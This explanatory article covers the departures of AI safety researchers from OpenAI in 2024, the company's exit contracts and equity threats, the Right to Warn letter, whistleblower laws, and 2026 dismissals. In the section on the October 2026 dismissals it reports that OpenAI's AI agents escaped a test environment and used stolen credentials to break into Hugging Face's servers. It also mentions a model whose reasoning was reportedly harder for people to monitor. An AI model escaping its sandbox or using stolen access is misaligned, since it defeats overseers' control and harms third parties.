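# Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024

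## OpenAI's safety teams and who left in 2024

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and in 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise the money needed for large AI systems. In 2024, many of the employees who worked on the long-term dangers of such systems left. William Saunders, who managed a small technical team, resigned in February, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, resigned in April. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the head of alignment, Jan Leike, left in May. Several of those who left said publicly that they no longer trusted the company with the technology it was trying to build, though exit contracts limited what some of them could say.

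### What OpenAI said it was building

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on what a system can do in the economy, regardless of whether it thinks as a person does. People can disagree about which work is economically valuable and how much of it counts as "most". Another page on the company's website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, used a vaguer phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans".

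OpenAI also promised in the charter to do the research needed to make AGI safe. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. People who feared advanced AI could therefore see the company as a sensible place to work, and Leike said when he resigned that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do his research. In April 2026 the chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that give AGI less weight than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

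### What the safety staff did

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One of OpenAI's main techniques was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. On 5 July 2023 the company announced a new team, Superalignment, to work on aligning AI systems whose answers people can no longer reliably judge. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Sutskever and Leike as the team's leaders. In it, the company aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years and pledged computing power for the work. The team focused on superintelligence, a level of ability well above AGI, because the company was unsure how fast the technology would move and chose to prepare for the harder problem.

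The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to have it align stronger systems. To train it, the team would use AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also study how models generalize from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

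In *William S's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Saunders described his three years on the alignment team, which became Superalignment. He helped develop critiques, a technique in which one language model points out mistakes made by another. Later he worked on having a language model generate explanations of features, the patterns inside a network that respond to particular kinds of input. He then managed four people studying such features in context, and their work led to an open-source tool, the "transformer debugger".

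Governance staff worked on how the company should release its systems and what rules it and its competitors should follow. Miles Brundage led this work, first as head of Policy Research and then with the AGI Readiness team. He writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his teams started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and drove its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results. By 2024 he was advising executives and the board on OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI and the world's readiness to manage it. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes this as a narrowing of his job, which had once included present-day policy and methods for testing current models.

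Kokotajlo, who joined in 2022, also worked on governance. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he recalled a 2022 plan to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, obtain voluntary commitments about what companies would do once a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and offer the results as a template for legislation. Other employees worked on the safety of products already on sale, and a separate Preparedness team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. "Safety staff" at OpenAI can therefore mean a few dozen people or many more, and press accounts of the departures do not always make clear which.

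### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Some 738 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter asking for his return, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI staffers responsible for safety are jumping ship*, and Sutskever apologised and signed it too. Altman was back within days, and three board members who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had doubts about the company's culture before the crisis, but that its outcome "sort of sealed the deal".

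### The departures

Most dates in the table below come from the leavers' own announcements, often made a few days before their last day at work. Fortune (2024) dates Leike's post, "I resigned", to Tuesday 14 May, while Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* gives 15 May. A late-evening post in California would explain both dates. The evidence for Cullen O'Keefe is weaker, since Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe* inferred an April exit from his LinkedIn profile. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* covers the November resignations of Lilian Weng and Richard Ngo. The source for the two dismissals is The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which summarises reporting by Vox.

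| Date in 2024 | Person | Role | Manner of leaving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | William Saunders | Manager of a four-person alignment team | Resigned | William S |
| April (first reports) | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | Dismissed for alleged leaking, which he disputes | The Decoder |
| April (first reports) | Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment researcher | Dismissed for alleged leaking | The Decoder |
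| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Resigned | Goldman |
| April (apparently) | Cullen O'Keefe | Governance researcher | Resigned | Gizmodo |
| 14 May (announced) | Ilya Sutskever | Cofounder, chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | Resigned; later founded his own company | Fortune |
| 14 May (announced) | Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-head of Superalignment | Resigned; later joined Anthropic, a rival AI company | Fortune |
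| 14 May (gave notice) | Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher | Resigned | Her own post on X |
| August | John Schulman | Cofounder; led research on risks from stronger models after May | Resigned to join Anthropic | Transformer |
| 25 October (last day) | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Resigned | Meyer |
| 8 November (announced) | Lilian Weng | Vice president of research and safety | Resigned | Transformer |
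| 13 November (announced) | Richard Ngo | Governance researcher under Brundage | Resigned | Transformer |
| Late November | Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher under Brundage | Resigned | Her own farewell post |

Aschenbrenner and Izmailov did not resign over safety, although lists of departing researchers often include them without noting this. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security measures. He said he had removed anything sensitive before sending it to three outside researchers for feedback, and that this was normal practice at the company. He had also written a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign states and shared it with board members. By his account, the company gave him a formal warning for this and, when it fired him, told him that the memo was a major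 reason. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

The table leaves out some less prominent people. Goldman also names Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov, and Transformer adds Carroll Wainwright and Ryan Lowe. Senior people outside safety research also left, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in September.

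Signing the letter that supported Altman during the board crisis is poor evidence of who would stay at OpenAI, so the signatures don't show that the crisis caused all the departures. Gizmodo found that Leike, Aschenbrenner and Saunders were missing from a copy of the letter, but that copy had only 702 signatures, about three dozen short of the final number. Brundage was among the earliest to sign and left eleven months later.

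### How many left

Most accounts repeat an estimate from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in late August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. That is a loss of about 14 people, or 47%. He said of the departures, "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

The number is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, and its starting and remaining figures are both approximate. If there were 28 to 32 people at the start and 15 to 17 remained, the loss could be anywhere from 39% to 53%. He did not publish a list of the people he counted or say how he chose them. Leike had earlier put Superalignment alone at about 20 people, which would leave about ten for governance and everywhere else. The table and the two articles above name 18 people who had left by late August, four more than Kokotajlo's total, so he must have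 excluded some of them or counted replacements among those who remained. He could not have counted Brundage, Weng, Ngo or Campbell as departures, because they were still at the company.

Retellings have broadened the claim further. By October, Meyer was writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. That group is wider than the one Kokotajlo counted, since it would include people who work on current products.

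The most important unpublished figure is the turnover rate for the rest of OpenAI over the same months, since technology companies routinely lose staff. OpenAI's workforce grew from about 770 in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024, while the AGI safety group shrank, by Kokotajlo's figures. That contrast is suggestive, but growth depends on hiring as well as departures, so it cannot show whether safety researchers were more likely to quit than engineers or sales staff.

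OpenAI replied a day after the article appeared. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on both capability and safety, agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial, and said OpenAI would keep engaging with governments and others. The statement, as Goldman printed it, did not give a different figure. Kokotajlo's own qualification was more useful. He said he still had friends doing AGI safety work at OpenAI, and that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could pursue similar projects.

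How much the loss matters depends partly on what one thinks AGI safety research is for. Goldman cites several leading AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who considered the concern about a threat to humanity overhyped, and a smaller group would not greatly worry them. But she notes that researchers in this field also produced some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models, such as stopping them from writing malware or giving instructions for bioweapons. Losing such people may therefore affect a company's ordinary products too.

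### What became of the teams

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, a little over ten months into its four-year programme. The news broke on 17 May, three days after the team's two leaders announced their exits. Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Schulman was to lead work on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, but he left in August. By then OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions across all its projects, though an oversight committee does not replace a research group.

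OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left in October. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the remaining staff joined other teams. Brundage wrote that he was handing some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new group called Mission Alignment.

The name of that group has caused confusion. Altman announced the group on 25 September 2024 to promote the company's mission. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, the team explained the mission to employees and the public and checked that internal operations were consistent with it. It was not a successor to Superalignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees. This did not end any technical alignment programme. A company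 spokesperson, quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, called the change routine reorganisation and said the members were doing similar work elsewhere, but could not say where. Achiam became "chief futurist". In July 2026 he announced that he would leave at the end of the month after nearly nine years, without giving a specific reason, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*.

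A similar argument broke out in August 2026 over the Preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. The company denied this to Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now in charge of areas such as biological and cyber risk, but they disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team.

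## The exit contracts and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

When Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, few former OpenAI employees were publicly explaining why people were leaving. On 17 May, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper published one reason for the silence. OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had left a month earlier without signing.

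### How the contracts worked

At the time, OpenAI paid its employees partly in profit participation units (PPUs) rather than ordinary shares. A PPU was a contractual right to part of the company's future profits. The units vested, meaning that employees earned them in instalments as they stayed at the company. Equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay, and with OpenAI valued at some $80 billion, a few years' units could be worth millions of dollars. Staff at technology companies normally regard vested equity as their own, like salary they have already received.

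Under the terms governing OpenAI's units, which employees accepted when they joined, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose their vested units. A general release is usually a promise not to sue an employer over anything that happened during the job, so a new employee could read the clause and expect no further restrictions.

The General Release and Separation Agreement, which OpenAI presented to departing employees, added a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and a non-disparagement agreement that forbade criticism of the company for life. "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it," Piper wrote, so people who signed could not tell anyone why they had gone quiet. A duty of confidentiality alone would have let them call the company's leaders reckless as long as they gave away no secrets, but the non-disparagement agreement forbade this even if every fact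 behind the criticism was public. In return for signing, they kept the units they had already earned.

Vox published a second report on 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the contract allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to study them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

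Most departing employees signed. One who consulted a lawyer and refused received a second set of papers with a different threat, that he would be excluded from future tender offers if he did not sign. OpenAI organised these sales from time to time, and they were the only way for staff to turn their units into cash. The holding company's documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could sell and let it reduce to zero the vested units of any employee it dismissed.

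### What Kokotajlo expected to lose

Kokotajlo resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. He discussed the contract on LessWrong, in a thread started by the user simeon_c, who suggested that AI safety funders should compensate Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo wrote that he had wanted to remain able to criticise the company. He was not yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

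He guessed that the equity would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. In reply to another user's question, Kokotajlo clarified that the family had given up about $85 for every $15 it had left. By that estimate, the equity was worth between five and six times everything else the family owned.

*TIME* put the equity at about $2 million. By Kokotajlo's ratio, that would leave the family with roughly $350,000. *The New York Times* put it at about $1.7 million, which would leave $300,000. Neither figure is a market price, because nobody could trade PPUs freely. Their value depended on OpenAI's future profits and on whether the company would ever let him sell. Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value them.

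One commenter in the thread assumed Kokotajlo must mean unvested equity, which people ordinarily lose when they quit, but later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". Another thought a court would probably not uphold the threat, and that donors might do more good by paying for a lawsuit than by compensating one person. A ruling against OpenAI would have helped everyone who had signed, including people too worried about their equity to come forward.

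By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo avoided new confidentiality terms, but he was still bound by those he had accepted on joining OpenAI. Commenters disagreed about how much such terms matter. One had signed at least three NDAs with OpenAI for short visits and temporary work, and considered them normal. He or she objected mainly to secret non-disparagement agreements, because outsiders may mistake a signatory's silence for approval. Another replied that people bound by broad NDAs tend to say almost nothing about a company, to avoid legal risk. If that is right, former staff may have stayed quiet even after OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism.

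### OpenAI withdraws the terms

Altman wrote on X the day after the first Vox report that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, and apologised for it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before, which would have been around the time Kokotajlo left.

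The documents in Vox's second report cast doubt on these explanations. Kwon had signed a separation letter that said in plain language that leavers had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, which contained several clauses allowing OpenAI to cancel vested equity. Gizmodo took the papers as a sign that Altman did know. His signature makes him responsible for the terms, but it is weaker evidence that he had read them, since chief executives sign many long legal documents. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

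On 22 May OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them. In a memo to former staff that week, the company said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed.

Kokotajlo expected to lose his units but kept them. Many accounts still say that he gave up his equity, and he used similar words himself on LessWrong. He did take a real risk by refusing to sign, because the written terms at the time allowed OpenAI to cancel his units, and the company had made no public promise not to.

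### Why tender offers still mattered

A former employee could keep all their PPUs and still be unable to get any money for them. PPUs had no public market, so a holder who wanted cash needed OpenAI to hold a sale and let them take part. Anyone excluded would have had to wait for the company to distribute profits or go public, which might take many years or never happen. OpenAI could have excluded all its critics from every sale, and Altman's statement that it had never taken back vested equity would still have been true.

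Vox had found this threat in writing but did not report a case of OpenAI carrying it out. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This statement did not address how much each person could sell or whether refusing to sign would count against them. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI had set lower sale limits for some former employees, and then that it had changed its policy to let current and former staff take part in sales on equal terms.

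### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name, while the four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

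The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that governments know little about what happens inside them. Employees are among the few people who could warn the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws give them little help, because such laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

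1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff take concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
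4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding because it would sometimes excuse a breach of confidentiality. The signatories limited it by agreeing that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

OpenAI did not adopt the four principles. It replied much as it would in August to Kokotajlo's estimate of the departures, but added that employees could already use an anonymous hotline and approach its safety and security committee.

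### What has changed since the letter

OpenAI had met most of the first request two weeks before the letter appeared, when it dropped the non-disparagement terms, except in mutual agreements. Altman wrote in August 2024 that the company had also voided the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, credited the company for the change. But he added that staff might still fear other retaliation, "such as being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

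*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had sent a separate complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. This complaint had a firmer legal basis than a general warning about AI, because SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

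That summer, Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman about the company's safety commitments and its treatment of employees who raise concerns, and Senator Chuck Grassley asked about the agreements described in the complaint. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. Saunders called for stronger legal protection when he testified to the Senate in September.

California has since made part of the second request law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to let certain employees report concerns anonymously within the company and to tell them what happens to their reports. It also bars developers from punishing these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, and from using contracts to prevent such reports.

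The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The new rules also do not cover warnings to the press, the public or an independent research group, which the letter's third and fourth principles would have allowed.

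Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it covers contractors as well as employees, and applies to reports of dangers to public safety even if no law has been broken. It also prevents companies from using contracts to remove these protections. Like SB 53, it protects reports made to the authorities or within the company. Neither measure gives an employee the right to publish confidential information if those reports achieve nothing.

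### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, cited sources who said the company had accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Their case bears most directly on the letter's third request because it concerns what safety staff may discuss with outside experts.

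That July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In September, a news article described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak.

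The *Journal* later reported how the company looked for the source. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. The investigators found that the researchers had set messages to disappear. Many people use this setting for privacy, so it is poor evidence of a leak, but it may have deleted messages that could have cleared them.

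An OpenAI spokesperson said the three dismissed researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October the company wrote on X that the dismissals followed a breach of trust and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not specify what each person had done.

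The researchers gave more detail in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of the September article, and argued that it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor. Their accounts of the three cases differ:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The company was still writing its rules for such work at the time, and he tried to follow them as they stood. He said on X that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR.
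- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

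Only Korbak's and Balesni's explanations concern contact with outsiders, so "three researchers fired for talking to a safety group" may be too simple. The letter does not mention Greenblatt or the Signal chats. Neither side denies that safety staff worked with outside organisations, but they disagree about whether the researchers shared anything confidential and whether they followed the rules. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with such organisations. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 had led to a similar dispute.

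Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the dismissals as a warning against leaving oversight to the companies (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026). SB 53 would probably not have protected the researchers for contacting METR and Greenblatt, even if safety was their only motive. All three researchers worked on safety, so they may well have been covered employees, but neither METR nor Greenblatt is a government authority or a person within OpenAI.

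On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also raised a case in which two employees had used internal channels to warn executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

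## The reasons departing staff gave in public

The people who left OpenAI in 2024 gave four main reasons: they distrusted the company's leaders, lacked the resources for safety research, could not publish freely, or wanted to work independently. Several gave more than one. Two of the most senior, Sutskever and John Schulman, publicly praised the company as they left.

### Distrust of OpenAI's leaders

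On his LessWrong profile, Kokotajlo writes that he quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He was predicting the company's future conduct, not accusing it of having already released something catastrophic. He believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it.

The board crisis "sealed the deal" for him. Since then, he told Goldman, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, seemed to have been "consolidating power", while people who worked on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". He admitted that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. He thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI and did not regret joining, but he regretted not leaving before the crisis, when he was already considering it: "in retrospect, I should have just done it."

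Kokotajlo argued that employees get their sense of what is reasonable from the majority around them and from their own incentives. In his view, even if no one at OpenAI is lying, staff who gain from winning the race to AGI will tend to conclude that the company's victory would be good for humanity.

In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote a letter criticising OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. According to The Decoder, they wrote that they had resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly" develop its systems. Kokotajlo called the company's opposition "in some sense" a betrayal of the 2022 plan to use voluntary commitments as a template for legislation. Both men had left months before the dispute, so it cannot have caused their distrust, though it may have confirmed it.

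Saunders took longer to explain why he left. In spring 2024, posting as William_S, he announced that he had resigned in February and described his work, but gave no reason for leaving. When a reader asked why he had written the post, he answered, "No comment." Another reader guessed that a contract barred him from mentioning the contract itself. By 7 June, about two weeks after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, he was discussing his departure at length in the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024). The timing suggests that the contract had kept him quiet, though he may also have needed time to decide what to say.

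In July Saunders told another podcaster, Alex Kantrowitz, that he had sometimes wondered whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo program or the Titanic. "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI," he said, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. People called the Titanic unsinkable, and it carried too few lifeboats. Apollo 13 also went badly wrong, but NASA had built in enough redundancy to bring the crew home. Saunders was asking whether OpenAI was preparing for failures it could foresee. He thought OpenAI intended to change the world but released its systems with priorities "more like a product company", as quoted in Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left*. One possible precaution would be to delay a new model to give researchers time to study the harm it might do. The disasters he had in mind included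 large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Saunders set out the technical part of his argument in an essay on the race to AGI. He wrote that systems smarter than their supervisors will "predictably" create new control problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Some of his colleagues expected such systems within a few years. If they were right, OpenAI could foresee the danger and had limited time to prepare.

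*Business Insider* pointed out to Saunders that Apollo had safety lapses of its own. He replied that no new technology can have "zero risk" and that he wanted the company to take "all possible reasonable steps". That standard is sensible but loose, since OpenAI could accept it and still disagree with him about which steps were reasonable. His answer was to involve outsiders. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* argues that staff should be able to get their concerns addressed without having to trust the company. In September 2024, he told the Senate that he had "lost faith" in OpenAI making responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024).

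Richard Ngo, who left in November, sounded more uncertain. In a message to colleagues quoted by Transformer, he said he still had "a lot of unanswered questions" about the past year, and that this had weakened his confidence that his work there would do the world good. He was probably thinking of the board crisis, which took place the same week a year earlier, and what followed. But he said his decision had "no single main driver", according to Data Center Dynamics. OpenAI's mission was to make AGI "go well". Ngo thought the company was on track to make AGI, but he had gradually found it much harder than he expected to help with the "go well" part, above all in preventing risks to humanity's existence. He might have had that difficulty even under leaders he trusted completely. He also wrote that he had "really enjoyed" his time there.

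### Leike's dispute over priorities

Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May 2024, three days after he announced it. He wrote that he and OpenAI's leaders had long disagreed over what the company should put first, and that they had "finally reached a breaking point". He wanted much more of the company's effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his list of areas for this work, which included security, monitoring, alignment, social impact and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. "Over the past years," he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

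Leike complained about how the company divided its money, staff and attention. Unlike Kokotajlo, he did not say that he had lost trust in anyone, and he did not name Altman. He thought employees could still change the company, and told them he was counting on them to "'ship' the cultural change that's needed", as Fortune reported. He posted this five days before OpenAI withdrew its ban on criticism, when former staff still had reason to fear for their equity.

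Gretchen Krueger had given notice a few hours before she heard about Sutskever and Leike, and she stressed that she had decided independently. "I share their concerns," she wrote, adding that she had "additional and overlapping concerns", according to Business Insider. She wanted OpenAI to improve:

- how it made decisions, documented them and enforced its own policies
- its accountability and transparency
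- the care with which it used its own technology
- its efforts to limit harm to equality, rights and the environment

Most of these faults would matter even if AGI never arrived, so someone who rejects Kokotajlo's fears could still accept Krueger's criticisms. She also warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, took her to be suggesting that OpenAI was doing this, but the sentence Goldman quotes is about "tech companies in general". Krueger said that many colleagues were still working on policy and ethics at OpenAI.

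### The pledge of 20% of computing power

Leike's remark about computing power drew attention to a promise he had not mentioned in his posts. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Compute" is the industry's word for computing power. The words "to date" fixed the total at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by that July, so the amount would not grow as the company acquired more chips. The pledge did not include a schedule. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never learned which of several readings was correct:

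- 20% each year for four years
- 5% a year for four years
- 1% or 2% for the first three years, with the bulk of the commitment in the fourth

About half a dozen people familiar with the team spoke to Kahn, all anonymously because they feared for their jobs, equity or both. They agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned them down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

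Five sources said the compute shortage grew worse after the board crisis. Sutskever did not return to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the quarrel between Sutskever and Altman cannot fully explain it. The team produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

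In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. If that percentage uses the same base as the pledge, it is well below an even pace of 5% a year. It would be consistent with the pledge only if the pledge allowed OpenAI to leave most of the compute until the fourth year. On that reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, but it dissolved the team that month with more than three years of the programme left.

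The refusals are stronger evidence than the percentages. A company that meant to deliver a large amount of compute would have had little reason to keep rejecting requests from a team still far below its promised total, whereas a low share in the first year might have been part of a slow schedule.

### OpenAI's reply to Leike

Altman and Brockman answered Leike on X on 18 May. They thanked him and said the company's safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They were not sure when they would reach their safety standard for releases, and wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". The passages Axios and Kahn quote from the reply don't mention the team's compute.

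Altman and Brockman defended a different approach to safety. In the text published in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding" could help show the way. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models already in development and less research on how to control much stronger ones.

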